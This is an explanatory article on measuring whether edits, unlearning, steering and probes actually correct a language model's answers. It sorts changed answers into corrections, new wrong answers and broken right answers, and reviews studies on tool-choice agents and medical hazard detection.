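# Measuring whether a changed AI model gives the right answer or only a different one

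## What is changed in a model, and what a test compares

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on very large collections of writing, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts well what comes next. The weights end up storing facts, grammar and style, but also mistakes, outdated information and private details. Training a new model to fix one of these problems costs far too much, so researchers have developed ways to change one thing in a finished model and leave the rest alone. The change shows in the model's answers, but a new answer may still be wrong, and the model may still contain the old answer even if it no longer gives it.

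Suppose a user asks a model for the founding year of the World Health Organization, and it answers 1946. The true year is 1948. According to WHO, its constitution was adopted on 22 July 1946 but entered into force only on 7 April 1948. Someone could defend 1946 under a loose reading of "founding", so a tester has to fix the reference answer (here 1948) before the test begins. If somebody then intervenes in the model and asks again, it may answer 1948, 1949, or still 1946, or it may decline to answer.

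### Reading an answer off a model

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so testers usually add logarithms instead. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give the standard form, with x for the question and y for an answer of m tokens:

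log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Suppose the invented model splits a year into two tokens. It gives "19" a probability of 0.90, and after "19" it gives "46" a probability of 0.50, "48" 0.30 and "49" 0.05. The answer 1946 has a probability of 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45, while 1948 has 0.27 and 1949 has 0.045. The table compares these figures with a second invented set for the same model after an intervention.

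| Reply | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 1948 (true) | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 1949 | 0.045 | 0.60 |
| Any other reply | 0.235 | 0.15 |

A model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, so "the model's answer" depends on how the tester selects one of them.

In free generation, the method closest to ordinary use, the model writes its reply token by token. Under greedy decoding, the software picks the most probable token at each step, so this model writes 1946 before the intervention and 1949 after it. Under sampling, the software draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the untouched model would write 1946 in about 45 runs out of 100 and 1948 in about 27. Two sampled answers can therefore differ even when the model is unchanged.

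Written replies are also hard to mark, because a model can express the same answer in many ways. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) describes a common shortcut, which is to search the reply for the expected string. If the expected founding date is 1948, a reply that gives 1946 but adds that the constitution took effect in 1948 would wrongly pass. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* proposes a more careful procedure, in which a second language model judges whether the reply agrees with a reference answer. This avoids the crude errors of string matching, but Biderman and colleagues point out that the best automatic judges of whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models.

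Multiple choice avoids most of the marking problem by fixing the possible answers in advance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two ways to score it. The tester can let the model generate a letter, or compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and count the question as right if the correct letter is the most probable. Comparing probabilities is quick, but it looks only at the first token of a reply the model never finishes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) explains that this can mislead because a model trained for conversation may begin with "Sure", or refuse, and the ranking of the letters is then a poor guide to what it would have written. The letter A can also rank first merely because it is an article, as in "A possible answer could be C", an example from *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question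 Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025).

Some testers leave out the answer letters and choose the option whose full text the model gives the highest probability. This lowers the scores of longer options, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. A common fix is to divide the log-probability by the option's length. The problem doesn't arise when the options are four-digit years, since they are all the same length.

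The choice of wrong options matters more. If the tester offers 1946, 1948, 1951 and 1960 and scores the years themselves, the altered model in the table picks 1948 and passes. If 1949 replaces 1951, it fails. This assumes that showing the options does not shift the probabilities, though in practice it may. *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) distinguishes plausible wrong options from random ones. For a question about the first European country to abolish capital punishment, its random options include "Ballet", which a model can rule out without knowing anything about capital punishment.

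The narrowest reading compares only the probabilities of two fixed answers. Pohl and colleagues describe its use with CounterFact, a dataset for testing edits. Each test has an old answer and a new one, and counts as a success if the changed model assigns the new one a higher probability. In the table, with 1946 as the old answer and 1948 as the new one, the result is a clear success because 1948 is four times as probable as 1946 (0.20 against 0.05). Yet the model would write 1949, which the comparison misses because it is outside the pair. The true year has also become less probable, falling from 0.27 to 0.20, and wins only because 1946 has fallen further. The comparison can still detect shifts in the model's probabilities that are too small to change its written replies.

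Access also limits what a test can compare. Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces do not release token probabilities. An outside tester of a model behind such an interface can use only the text it produces.

### Ways of changing a model

Some interventions change a model's weights, and others change its activations. The weights stay the same from one question to the next. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the model's layers compute from the weights and each new input.

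Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) surveys variants that need fewer computing resources because they train only a small part of the model or a small module added to it.

Knowledge editing aims to change a single fact. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes an edit as a subject, a relation, the original object and the target object, such as the United Kingdom, "the Prime Minister of", Boris Johnson and Keir Starmer. For the invented model, these would be the World Health Organization, "founding year", 1946 and 1948. A common family of methods treats certain layers as a lookup table, in which a weight matrix W turns a vector k, representing the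 subject, into a vector v that carries the attribute, so that Wk = v. These methods look for a change Δ to the matrix such that (W + Δ)k gives the vector for the new object, while the results for other facts change as little as possible. The calculation doesn't depend on the target being true, so the same procedure would install 1949. Researchers often choose false targets because a model may already give the true answer, and then the test could not show that the edit had done anything. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and place the new fact before the user's question.

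Steering changes a model's activations while it runs but not its weights, so the original behavior returns when the steering stops. The usual method adds a fixed vector d, multiplied by a chosen strength α, to the activations h at some layer, so that later layers work from h + αd. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common way to obtain the vector, which is to average the model's activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples and take the difference. The vector is the same for every question, but its effect depends on the activations it is added to and on how the remaining layers process the sum. A vector built from truthful and deceptive statements in general might push the invented model away from 1946, but it doesn't specify 1948 as the answer.

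Unlearning aims to remove the influence of data the developer doesn't want in the model, such as private records or dangerous instructions. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual definitions: the forget set is the training data whose influence should be removed, the retain set is the rest of the training data, and the goal is a model that behaves as though it had never seen the forget set. Retraining on the retain set alone achieves this by definition, and practical methods try to approximate the result without full retraining. Many of them fine-tune the model on a combined objective, which Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write as L = L_f + λL_r. Here L_f pushes the model away from the forget set, L_r keeps its behaviour on the retain set steady, and λ sets the balance between them.

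The full retain set is seldom available, so *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) replaces it with a small sample made up of general text and material close in subject to the forget set. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) stress that the retain side represents every fact outside the target, whereas forgetting has to hold for the target facts under many different wordings. A model that has unlearned the founding year of the World Health Organization should fail to give it however the user phrases the question, but should still answer correctly when asked what the organisation does.

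A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations, without changing the model. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about that property, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that this does not show that the model uses the information when it answers.

### The same reply under two aims

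Suppose that the intervention on the first model was an attempt to correct it. If it now answers 1948, the attempt has worked, at least for this question. If it answers 1949 it has left one wrong answer for another, and its user is no better informed than before. A reply of 1946 means that the intervention had no visible effect. Declining to answer is harder to place: the false statement has gone, which may be worth something, but the user asked for a year and did not get one. (A full count would also take in questions that the model answered correctly beforehand and now gets wrong.)

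A test that checks only whether the answer changed would treat 1948, 1949 and a refusal alike. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) formally defines editing so that the edited model must differ from the original on the chosen piece of knowledge and agree with it on everything else. An answer of 1949 meets the first condition as written. The paper's text separates edits that correct an error from edits that install a falsehood, but the formula does not include this distinction.

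When a model abandons the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, only the right one is left. With more than two options, it can switch to another wrong answer. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) makes this point about steering AI agents that must choose between calling a tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and declining.

Suppose a second invented model rightly answers 1948, and its developer tries to make it unlearn the founding year. If it still answers 1948, the unlearning seems to have failed. If it answers 1949, the developer may be satisfied, because a model that had never read the relevant texts could make the same guess. These judgements reverse those for the first model, where 1948 counted as a success and 1949 as a failure, because editing and unlearning have different aims. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues,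 2025) describes editing as working towards a state of knowledge specified in advance, and unlearning as removing or withholding information without necessarily replacing it.

The example by itself supports only the judgement "may be acceptable". Deciding whether 1949, a refusal or an even spread over many years is the best outcome requires a standard, usually the behaviour of a reference model retrained without the forget set.

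A tester can judge the new answer to a given prompt by comparing it with a reference, but the reply doesn't show whether the old answer is still in the model. The first model might answer 1948 after an edit, yet when a user asks how old the organisation was in 1956, it might say ten years, which follows from 1946, instead of eight, which follows from 1948. The second might write 1949 while its weights still store 1948, in which case the developer has suppressed the knowledge without removing it. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only suppress it, because a legal duty to delete someone's data may require removal, whereas a filter on harmful knowledge may need only suppression.

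The two questions can also have opposite answers for the same intervention. A steering vector that moves the first model's answer from 1946 to 1948 has produced the true year, but the old answer is still in the model because the weights are unchanged. Edits and unlearning usually do change the weights, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to them. A low probability for the old answer on one prompt could mean that the model has lost the information or only that it fails to produce it on that prompt. To tell which, a tester needs other evidence, from differently worded questions, the model's activations, or its response to a little further training.

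## Counting where a changed answer ends up

One question shows only one result of an intervention. To judge the intervention as a whole, a tester puts many questions to the model before and after it, marks every answer against a reference, and counts what became of each. Li and Li use five outcomes for this, three for answers that were wrong at the start and two for answers that were right. For the founding year of the World Health Organization, with 1948 as the reference, they look like this:

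| Answer before | Answer after | Outcome | Number of such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 1946 | Wrong answer kept | K |
| 1946 | 1948 | Correction | C |
| 1946 | 1949 | Other wrong answer | O |
| 1948 | 1948 | Right answer kept | P |
| 1948 | 1946 or 1949 | Broken answer | B |

Before the intervention, the model got W = K + C + O questions wrong and R = P + B questions right. Some interventions act only on selected questions, so it is also useful to count Rₜ, the number of initially right answers that the intervention acted on.

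### Rates built on the five outcomes

| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Change rate | (C + O + B) / (W + R) |
| Correction rate | C / W |
| Target-hit rate | C / (C + O) |
| Target gain | (C − O) / W |
| Net gain | C − B |
| Broken share of all right answers | B / R |
| Broken share of touched right answers | B / Rₜ |

The change rate is a poor guide to quality, because corrections, new wrong answers and broken answers all raise it. On a synthetic arithmetic task in *ChainSearch* (2026), steering at more points in the model's reasoning changed the results of more of the 512 test problems, but most of the additional changes made the results worse.

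The target-hit rate is the share of changed wrong answers that became right. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoPID*, amplified part of the image information inside models that answer questions about pictures. Among questions with at least three options, 678 wrong answers changed and 74.0% of them became right, compared with the 34.1% expected from random switching. However, an intervention can have a high target-hit rate and still correct very few of the wrong answers. If it changes 10 of 100 wrong answers and 9 of the 10 become right, its target-hit rate is 90%, but its correction rate is 9% because 91 of the 100 answers are still wrong.

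Target gain combines the two concerns. Write X for the wrong answers that changed (C + O) and h for the target-hit rate. Then C = hX and O = (1 − h)X, and so

target gain = (X / W) × (2h − 1)

Target gain is positive exactly when more than half of the changed wrong answers became right, and its size grows with the share of wrong answers that the intervention changed. Subtracting O penalizes an intervention for swapping one wrong answer for another, even though the swap doesn't lower accuracy. Accuracy can therefore rise while target gain is negative, because target gain measures how well the intervention directs changed answers to the right one. On yes-no questions O is always zero, so the target-hit rate is uninformative because it is 100% whenever any wrong answer changes.

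Net gain, divided by the number of questions, is the change in accuracy. It contains C and B but not O.

The two broken shares have the same numerator, but the choice of denominator can make the damage look small or large. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studied replacing an old model with a new one, named broken answers "negative flips" and divided them by all test questions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, keep the name "negative flip rate" but divide by the questions that the old model got right. In one of their comparisons, version 0.3 of the Mistral model scored 1.8 percentage points higher than version 0.2 on a mathematics benchmark of 5,000 problems, but failed on 248 of the 449 problems that version 0.2 had solved. The negative flip rate is 55% by Sheng and Lu's definition and about 5% by the older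 one.

When an intervention touches only some of the right answers, dividing the number it broke by all right answers counts some that it could not have broken. The share broken among the right answers it touched is therefore at least as large as the share broken among all right answers, and often much larger.

### An experiment with four possible actions

In September 2026, Li and Li tested these distinctions on agents, which are models that can call outside tools such as a flight search. Before any tool runs, the model must choose whether to call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly, or say that it cannot help. The questions come from *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a benchmark built from an existing set of human-written requests with known tool calls.

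Ross and colleagues used a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, to pick out the requests that nobody could answer without a tool, for instance because they needed live information. For these requests, the right action is to call the tool. The same model then wrote two kinds of variant. One left out a detail that the tool requires, so the right action is to ask for it. The other was a related request that the tool could not serve, so the right action is to decline. Of the resulting 3,652 questions, 1,295 call for a tool, 1,062 for a follow-up question and 1,295 for declining. Answering directly is always wrong, because the answer would be invented.

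The tester supplies a complete reply for each action, rather than having the model write its choice, and counts the reply the model rates most probable as its decision. Ross and colleagues preferred this to asking the model for the letter of an option because the order and number of listed options can distort the result.

Li and Li sort errors by direction, meaning the right action and the action the model chose instead. Calling a tool when the model should have declined is one direction, and each direction has its own steering vector. A probe, which they call a router, uses the activations at one layer to estimate whether the current question belongs to one of these error types. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the software runs the question again with the vector added at an earlier layer. Otherwise, it keeps the original decision.

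Li and Li ran this procedure on seven models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. They used four of them (Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) for exploration while developing the method. For the other three (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B), they fixed the vectors, thresholds and pass marks before looking at the test questions.

Phi-3.5-mini is the only exploratory case with surviving records of individual questions. On 548 test questions the router picked out 293, of which the model had first answered 200 wrongly and 93 rightly. Steering then had these results:

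- Of the 200 wrong decisions, 107 became right, 46 turned into another error and 47 stayed as they were.
- Of the 93 right decisions, 41 survived and 52 broke.

The net gain is 107 − 52 = +55, which raises accuracy by about ten percentage points. The target-hit rate is 107 / 153, or 70%. The correction rate among treated errors is 53.5%, and the target gain is (107 − 46) / 200, or 30.5%. The broken share is 20% of all 264 right answers but 56% of the touched ones. When the router fired on a question the model would have handled correctly, the user was therefore more likely than not to get a wrong decision.

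A stricter router did not help. Even with the threshold at 0.9, steering turned more than half of the right decisions it was applied to into wrong ones, and the router's scores did not distinguish these from the decisions that stayed right.

### Different results with the same net gain

Suppose two other, invented interventions had acted on the same 200 wrong and 93 right decisions. Each corrects 60 of the wrong decisions and makes 5 of the right ones wrong.

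| | Phi-3.5-mini | Invented A | Invented B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 107 | 60 | 60 |
| Other wrong answers | 46 | 0 | 140 |
| Wrong answers kept | 47 | 140 | 0 |
| Broken answers | 52 | 5 | 5 |
| **Net gain** | **+55** | **+55** | **+55** |
| Decisions changed | 205 | 65 | 205 |
| Target-hit rate | 70% | 100% | 30% |
| Target gain | 30.5% | 30% | −40% |
| Broken share of touched right answers | 56% | 5% | 5% |

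The real intervention and interventions A and B all raise accuracy by the same amount. Intervention A would suit a developer who must protect decisions that are already correct, since it breaks a tenth as many of them as the real intervention. Intervention B also breaks few, but it changes 140 wrong decisions to different wrong ones. Reporting the change rate as well would not distinguish B from the real intervention, because both changed 205 decisions. Accuracy gain and change rate together cannot replace the five counts, and a developer could turn any number of the remaining wrong answers into different wrong answers without affecting the net gain.

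Li and Li's repeated runs show the same thing with real data. They ran the whole procedure on Phi-3.5-mini under five random seeds, choosing the threshold and steering strength again for three of them. Net gain stayed between +53 and +67, but the number of broken answers ranged from 16 to 52.

Net gain can also be higher for the more damaging of two options. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the router corrected 92 answers and broke 13, a net gain of +79 and a ratio of 7.1 corrections per broken answer. Steering without the router had a higher net gain, +94, but made only 5.3 corrections per broken answer.

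One of Li and Li's illustrations explains why the number of changes says so little. A model has a flight-search tool, and steering moves its decision from calling that tool to asking the user for information. They describe three requests on which this same change occurs:

- The user has not said where the flight should leave from, and the model had made up a departure city. Asking is right, so the change is a correction.
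- The user wants the status of a flight, which the search tool cannot provide. The model should decline, but now it asks for a flight number that it has no way to use. The change leads to another wrong answer.
- The user has given every detail, and the tool call was right. The model now asks a needless question, so the change breaks a right answer.

Accuracy changes by +1, 0 and −1 in the three cases. A tester who logs only the actions before and after would record three identical events, and one who adds up the accuracy changes would get zero.

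Cancellation of this kind is common outside steering too. Makers of models compressed to save memory usually cite unchanged accuracy as proof that compression did no harm. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found compressed models with nearly the same accuracy as the originals, even though many answers had changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *After the Fix* (2026) compares AI agents that work from a memory of earlier tasks, before and after that memory is corrected. In one setting, out of every hundred tasks, the agents succeeded at ten they had failed before the correction and failed ten they had completed, so the success rate stayed at 45%.

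*After the Fix* also considers which version of the agent should count as "before". In another setting, correcting the memory turned 46 failures into successes and only two successes into failures. But the agent had already solved 22 of those 46 tasks when it had no memory. The faulty memory had made the agent fail them, so they count as corrections if "before" is the agent with that memory, and as right answers kept if it is the agent without memory.

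### Why small break rates can outweigh large correction rates

Correction and break rates have different denominators, so comparing the two percentages directly can mislead. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked a model whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. A prompt requesting an objective, neutral evaluation corrected 20.5% of the wrong answers and broke 3.6% of the right ones, yet it broke more answers than it corrected, for a net gain of −83. Their own method, which shifts the scores of "yes" and "no" for selected documents, corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and broke 1.3% of the right ones, for a net gain of +201.

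The published figures imply that the model started with roughly 2,200 wrong answers and 15,000 right ones. The prompt therefore corrected about 450 answers and broke about 540. More generally, if an intervention corrects a share c of the wrong answers and breaks a share b of the right ones, its net gain is cW − bR, which is positive only if

c / b > R / W

Here R / W is nearly 7. The ratio c / b was 5.7 for the prompt and 13.6 for the selective method. The threshold R / W rises with the model's accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time, an intervention has to correct wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it breaks right ones to raise accuracy. A correction rate measured on a weak model is therefore little evidence of whether the same intervention would benefit a strong one.

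Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they compared which parts of a model's internal representation to amplify. The choice that corrected the most wrong answers (7.5%) also made 4.6% of right answers wrong, and accuracy fell by 0.27 percentage points. Another choice corrected only 3.9% of wrong answers but made just 1.4% of right answers wrong, and accuracy rose by 0.47 points.

### Checking the steering against random vectors

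A positive net gain doesn't prove that a steering vector encodes anything about the error, since any vector of the same length may correct some answers by chance. Li and Li therefore ran controls. On Phi-3.5-mini, the real vectors produced a net gain of 55. A random vector of the same length gained 14, as did the real vectors reversed. Injecting the real vectors at another layer gained 3, and using the vector for one type of error on another type produced a net loss of 17.

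Two of the exploratory models failed the comparison with random vectors. On Mistral-7B, the real vector gained 12 while random vectors gained 29 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B, as many as 5 of 20 random vectors matched the real one. Both results come from secondary records, and a better vector might exist for either model, but as they stand they give no reason to credit the real vector with the improvement.

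For the three models with tests fixed in advance, Li and Li drew 59 random vectors each, gave them the same length as the real vector, and sent them through the same router. The comparison used target gain, and the p-value was

p = (1 + number of random vectors that did at least as well) / 60

No random vector corrected as many errors as the real vector on any of the three models, so p = 1/60, or 0.017, the lowest value that 59 vectors allow. On Qwen3-8B, the real vector made 38 corrections and the best random vector made 8. The counts were 37 and 2 on Qwen3-4B, and 17 and 0 on Gemma-2-9B. The direction of the vector clearly mattered, but the results of the sealed tests, which checked whether it turned enough errors into right answers, differed across the three models.

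### Ten conditions for calling a change a repair

Li and Li call a result a "repair" only if it meets ten conditions, which they wrote down before the first sealed test. Four of them check the experiment itself: the test set must contain at least 30 errors of the chosen type, a vector of zero strength must reproduce the original decisions exactly, the run must finish without technical failure, and the real vector must beat the random ones. The other six apply to three rates. Target gain must exceed zero, the target-hit rate must exceed 50%, and the share of all right answers that are broken must not exceed 5%. Each rate must meet its limit both at its measured value and at the unfavourable end of its 95% confidence interval.

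The 50% mark is higher than chance. A model that switches away from one of four actions and picks evenly among the other three would choose the right one a third of the time.

Li and Li calculated the intervals for target gain and target-hit rate by redrawing the errors at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculating the rates each time. A wide interval means a slightly different set of questions could have produced a quite different result. All three sealed tests concerned the same error, calling a tool when the model should have declined.

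| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of this type | 87 | 124 | 96 |
| Corrections | 38 | 37 | 17 |
| Other wrong answers | 14 | 27 | 10 |
| Target-hit rate | 73% | 58% | 63% |
| Lower end of its interval | 60% | 46% | 44% |
| Target gain | 27.6% | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| Lower end of its interval | 11.5% | −4.8% | −3.1% |
| Broken / touched right answers | 0 / 6 | 1 / 50 | 1 / 11 |
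| Net gain for this error type | +38 | +36 | +16 |
| Called a repair | yes | no | no |

All the measured values for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B pass. Both models fail only on the lower ends of the two intervals, which do not rule out that most of the changed errors went to another wrong action. With corrections of other error types included, the net gains of the two Qwen3 models are +40 and +39, so a tester who looked only at net gain would have had no reason to treat them differently.

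The refusals occurred because too few wrong answers changed. Li and Li calculated how many must change for a standard test to have an 80% chance of confirming that the target-hit rate is above one half. If the true rate is 73%, about 30 are enough, and Qwen3-8B had 52. At 63% the test needs 93, but Gemma-2-9B had 27. At 58% it needs 245, but Qwen3-4B had 64. At 55% it needs 620. The refusals therefore do not show that steering fails on these models, but a larger test might not have reversed them, because the true rates may be lower than the measured ones.

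The approval of Qwen3-8B also has a weak point, because the router touched only six right decisions. Steering broke none of them, but if the true break rate were p, the chance of seeing no break in n cases would be (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 6, that chance is still 5% when p is 39%, so six intact decisions cannot rule out serious damage. Showing that the break rate is below 5% takes at least 59 touched right answers with none broken. Qwen3-8B could be approved because the condition divides by all 211 right answers, most of which the router left alone. Li and Li acknowledge this and state that none of their models would pass if the condition counted only touched answers.

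Li and Li also compared steering on Qwen3-8B with a simpler method, score-shifting, which leaves the activations alone and adds a fixed amount to the model's final scores for the actions. Steering corrected 38 errors and score-shifting corrected 37. Steering changed another 14 errors to a different wrong action and score-shifting changed 21, so their target-hit rates were 73% and 64%. Neither difference in counts was statistically significant. A paired test, which considers only the questions on which the two methods had different results, gave p = 1.0 for the corrections and p = 0.189 for the other wrong answers, both above the usual limit of 0.05. They had not planned this comparison in advance either.

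On Qwen3-4B, score-shifting corrected 44 wrong decisions and steering corrected 37, but score-shifting also made six right decisions wrong, compared with one for steering. These figures don't support ranking either method above the other in general.

### When the five outcomes are hard to assign

Sorting answers this cleanly depends on a fixed list of actions, and free-text answers are harder to sort. Li and Li tried to include a benchmark on which the model writes its reply and a set of rules assigns it to one of four actions. The rules could not classify 7% of the replies. In a check with reworded questions, agreement was 0.56, below the 0.80 they had required. The reworded questions also gave weaker instructions about format, which may partly explain the low agreement. The benchmark also had too few errors of any one type, and they dropped it before steering anything.

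The count also requires one known right answer per question. If two actions are acceptable, a model can move from one right answer to another, which none of the five outcomes describes. A wrong reference answer does more harm, because a real correction can then be counted as a broken answer. The references in When2Call are machine-generated, and Li and Li did not recheck them. Their sealed results cover one type of error in three small models, on English text. The results also concern only the choice of action, so a model that rightly decides to search for flights may still search for the wrong date.

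Finally, the formulas give every question the same weight. In the flight example, a needless question takes the user a few seconds to answer, while a search from an invented city may lead to a useless booking. A developer who knows how much harm each outcome does can weight each of the five counts by that harm before adding them up, but only if the tester has reported all five.

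## Telling correction from random disturbance

When an intervention corrects a wrong answer, it may have carried information about the right answer, or it may have only made the model abandon its first choice for another that happened to be right. To tell the two apart, a tester needs to know how many corrections chance alone would produce.

### What luck alone would produce

Suppose a question has K options and the model has picked a wrong one. A disturbance dislodges that answer, and the model lands on any of the other K − 1 options with equal probability. Only one of them is right, so

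expected target-hit rate = 1 / (K − 1)

When a wrong answer changes at random to another option, the chance that the new answer is right is a quarter with five options, a third with four, and 100% on a yes-or-no task, where the only other option is the right one. When the model answers in its own words, there are so many possible wrong answers that a random change almost never produces the right one.

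Noise also reaches right answers, where it can only do harm. If it dislodges a share q of all answers, with W wrong and R right at the start, then

expected net gain = q × (W / (K − 1) − R)

This is positive only if the model's accuracy was below 1/K, the level of blind guessing. Noise spread over a whole test should therefore lower the accuracy of any reasonably good model. But if a tester intervenes only on questions that the model got wrong, R = 0 and the expected effect of noise is always a gain.

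This simple model can fail in two ways. First, an intervention may push the model towards one option, say B, whatever the question. The target-hit rate then depends on how often B is right in that test set, and can be anything from zero to 100%. Second, wrong answers may be easier to change than right ones, if the model was less sure of them. In Li and Li's test on Phi-3.5-mini, a random vector gained 14 decisions where the formula predicts a loss.

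Sampled answers can also change without any intervention. Suppose a tester twice asks the invented model 100 questions whose right answers each have a probability of 0.27, as 1948 did. The first run yields about 27 right answers and 73 wrong ones. In the second run, about 20 of the 73 wrong answers (27%) become right, and about 20 of the 27 right answers (73%) become wrong. The correction rate is therefore 27% even though the model is unchanged.

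Corrections and broken answers balance here because the two runs are interchangeable. Any rerun should therefore break about as many answers as it corrects, on average. In an accurate model, noise that is equally likely to change any answer should break more answers than it corrects, so noise and reruns set different baselines.

### Steering a model that misses medical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested four steering methods on a task with only two outcomes. They gave two models 400 short patient cases, which three physicians had labelled. Of these, 144 contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs, and 256 were benign. The models wrote advice in their own words, and software counted a hazard as detected if the advice contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Steerling-8B detected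 51 of the 144 hazards and Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65.

Steerling-8B routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, each with an activation that a tester can overwrite. For each case, Basu and colleagues overwrote the activations of the 20 concepts most closely associated with the case's kind of hazard.

They applied the other three methods to Qwen. One uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features. They fixed the 20 features most associated with hazards at their average level in detected cases. The other two, activation patching and the "truthfulness separator vector", are similar. Both add the difference between the model's average activations on detected hazards and on missed ones, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

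| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Right detections broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
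| Qwen: separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

Without the random control, someone could present the first row as a method that repairs a fifth of missed hazards, though with serious drawbacks. Changing random concepts repaired more, although a paired test found no significant difference (p = 0.84). Oddly, the best setting for hazard concepts was also zero, even though switching off a concept that signals danger should make the model miss more hazards.

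Switching off random concepts seems to have changed the answers much as a rerun would. The Steerling figures cover the 132 physician-written hazards, of which the model had originally detected 47, or 36%. If it had answered each case afresh with a 36% chance of detection, it would on average have corrected 30 misses and lost 30 detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 detections.

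Basu and colleagues set the autoencoder features to their usual level, doubled that level, and tried random features instead, but no output changed in any of these tests. They suggest that later layers compensate for a change made at a single layer. A fault that kept the intervention from reaching the model would also leave every output unchanged.

The separator vector did best. At strength 1 it did no better than a random vector, but at strength 5 it had a net gain of 10, while the random vector had a net loss of 6. At strength 10 it corrected 19 misses and broke 4 detections. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at this strength.

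Still, the +15 is weaker evidence of correction than it looks. The comparison covers only hazards, so a vector that made the model raise the alarm more often, whether or not there was a hazard, would correct misses and break few detections. It would also cause false alarms among the 256 benign cases, which these counts leave out. Basu and colleagues built the vector from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. They also sampled Qwen's original answers at random but used greedy decoding for the steered ones, so some answers may have changed for that reason alone. Even if we accept the result at face value, the best method left 60 of 79 missed hazards uncorrected.

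### Whether a probe shows that the model "knows"

Basu and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen's activations to separate hazards from benign cases. The best probe had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.982, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen benign case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Since Qwen's replies detected only 45% of hazards, Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has knowledge it fails to act on, and put the gap at 53 percentage points.

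That figure subtracts a detection rate from an AUROC, and the two measure different things. The probe classified 96% of cases correctly and Qwen's replies 70%, an accuracy gap of 26 points. Part of this gap comes from the phrase list used to mark the replies, which did not include advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined list raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%.

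The probe could also have used the source of the text as a shortcut. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, whereas 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that called every physician-written case a hazard and every real patient message benign would be right on 320 of the 400 cases, with an AUROC of about 0.83. The source alone does not explain the probe's AUROC of 0.98, but the difference need not come from medical judgement. The probe already reached 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, and Basu and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole input, so much of the score could come from the words in the message. Training and testing a probe on physician-written cases alone would at least remove the source shortcut.

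If "knows" means that the activations contain enough information to tell the two groups apart, the probe supports the claim for these 400 cases. It doesn't show that the model has worked out which patients are in danger, and no probe alone can show whether the model uses the information. The probe was trained on the physicians' labels, and the model's own computation may not rely on the same distinction.

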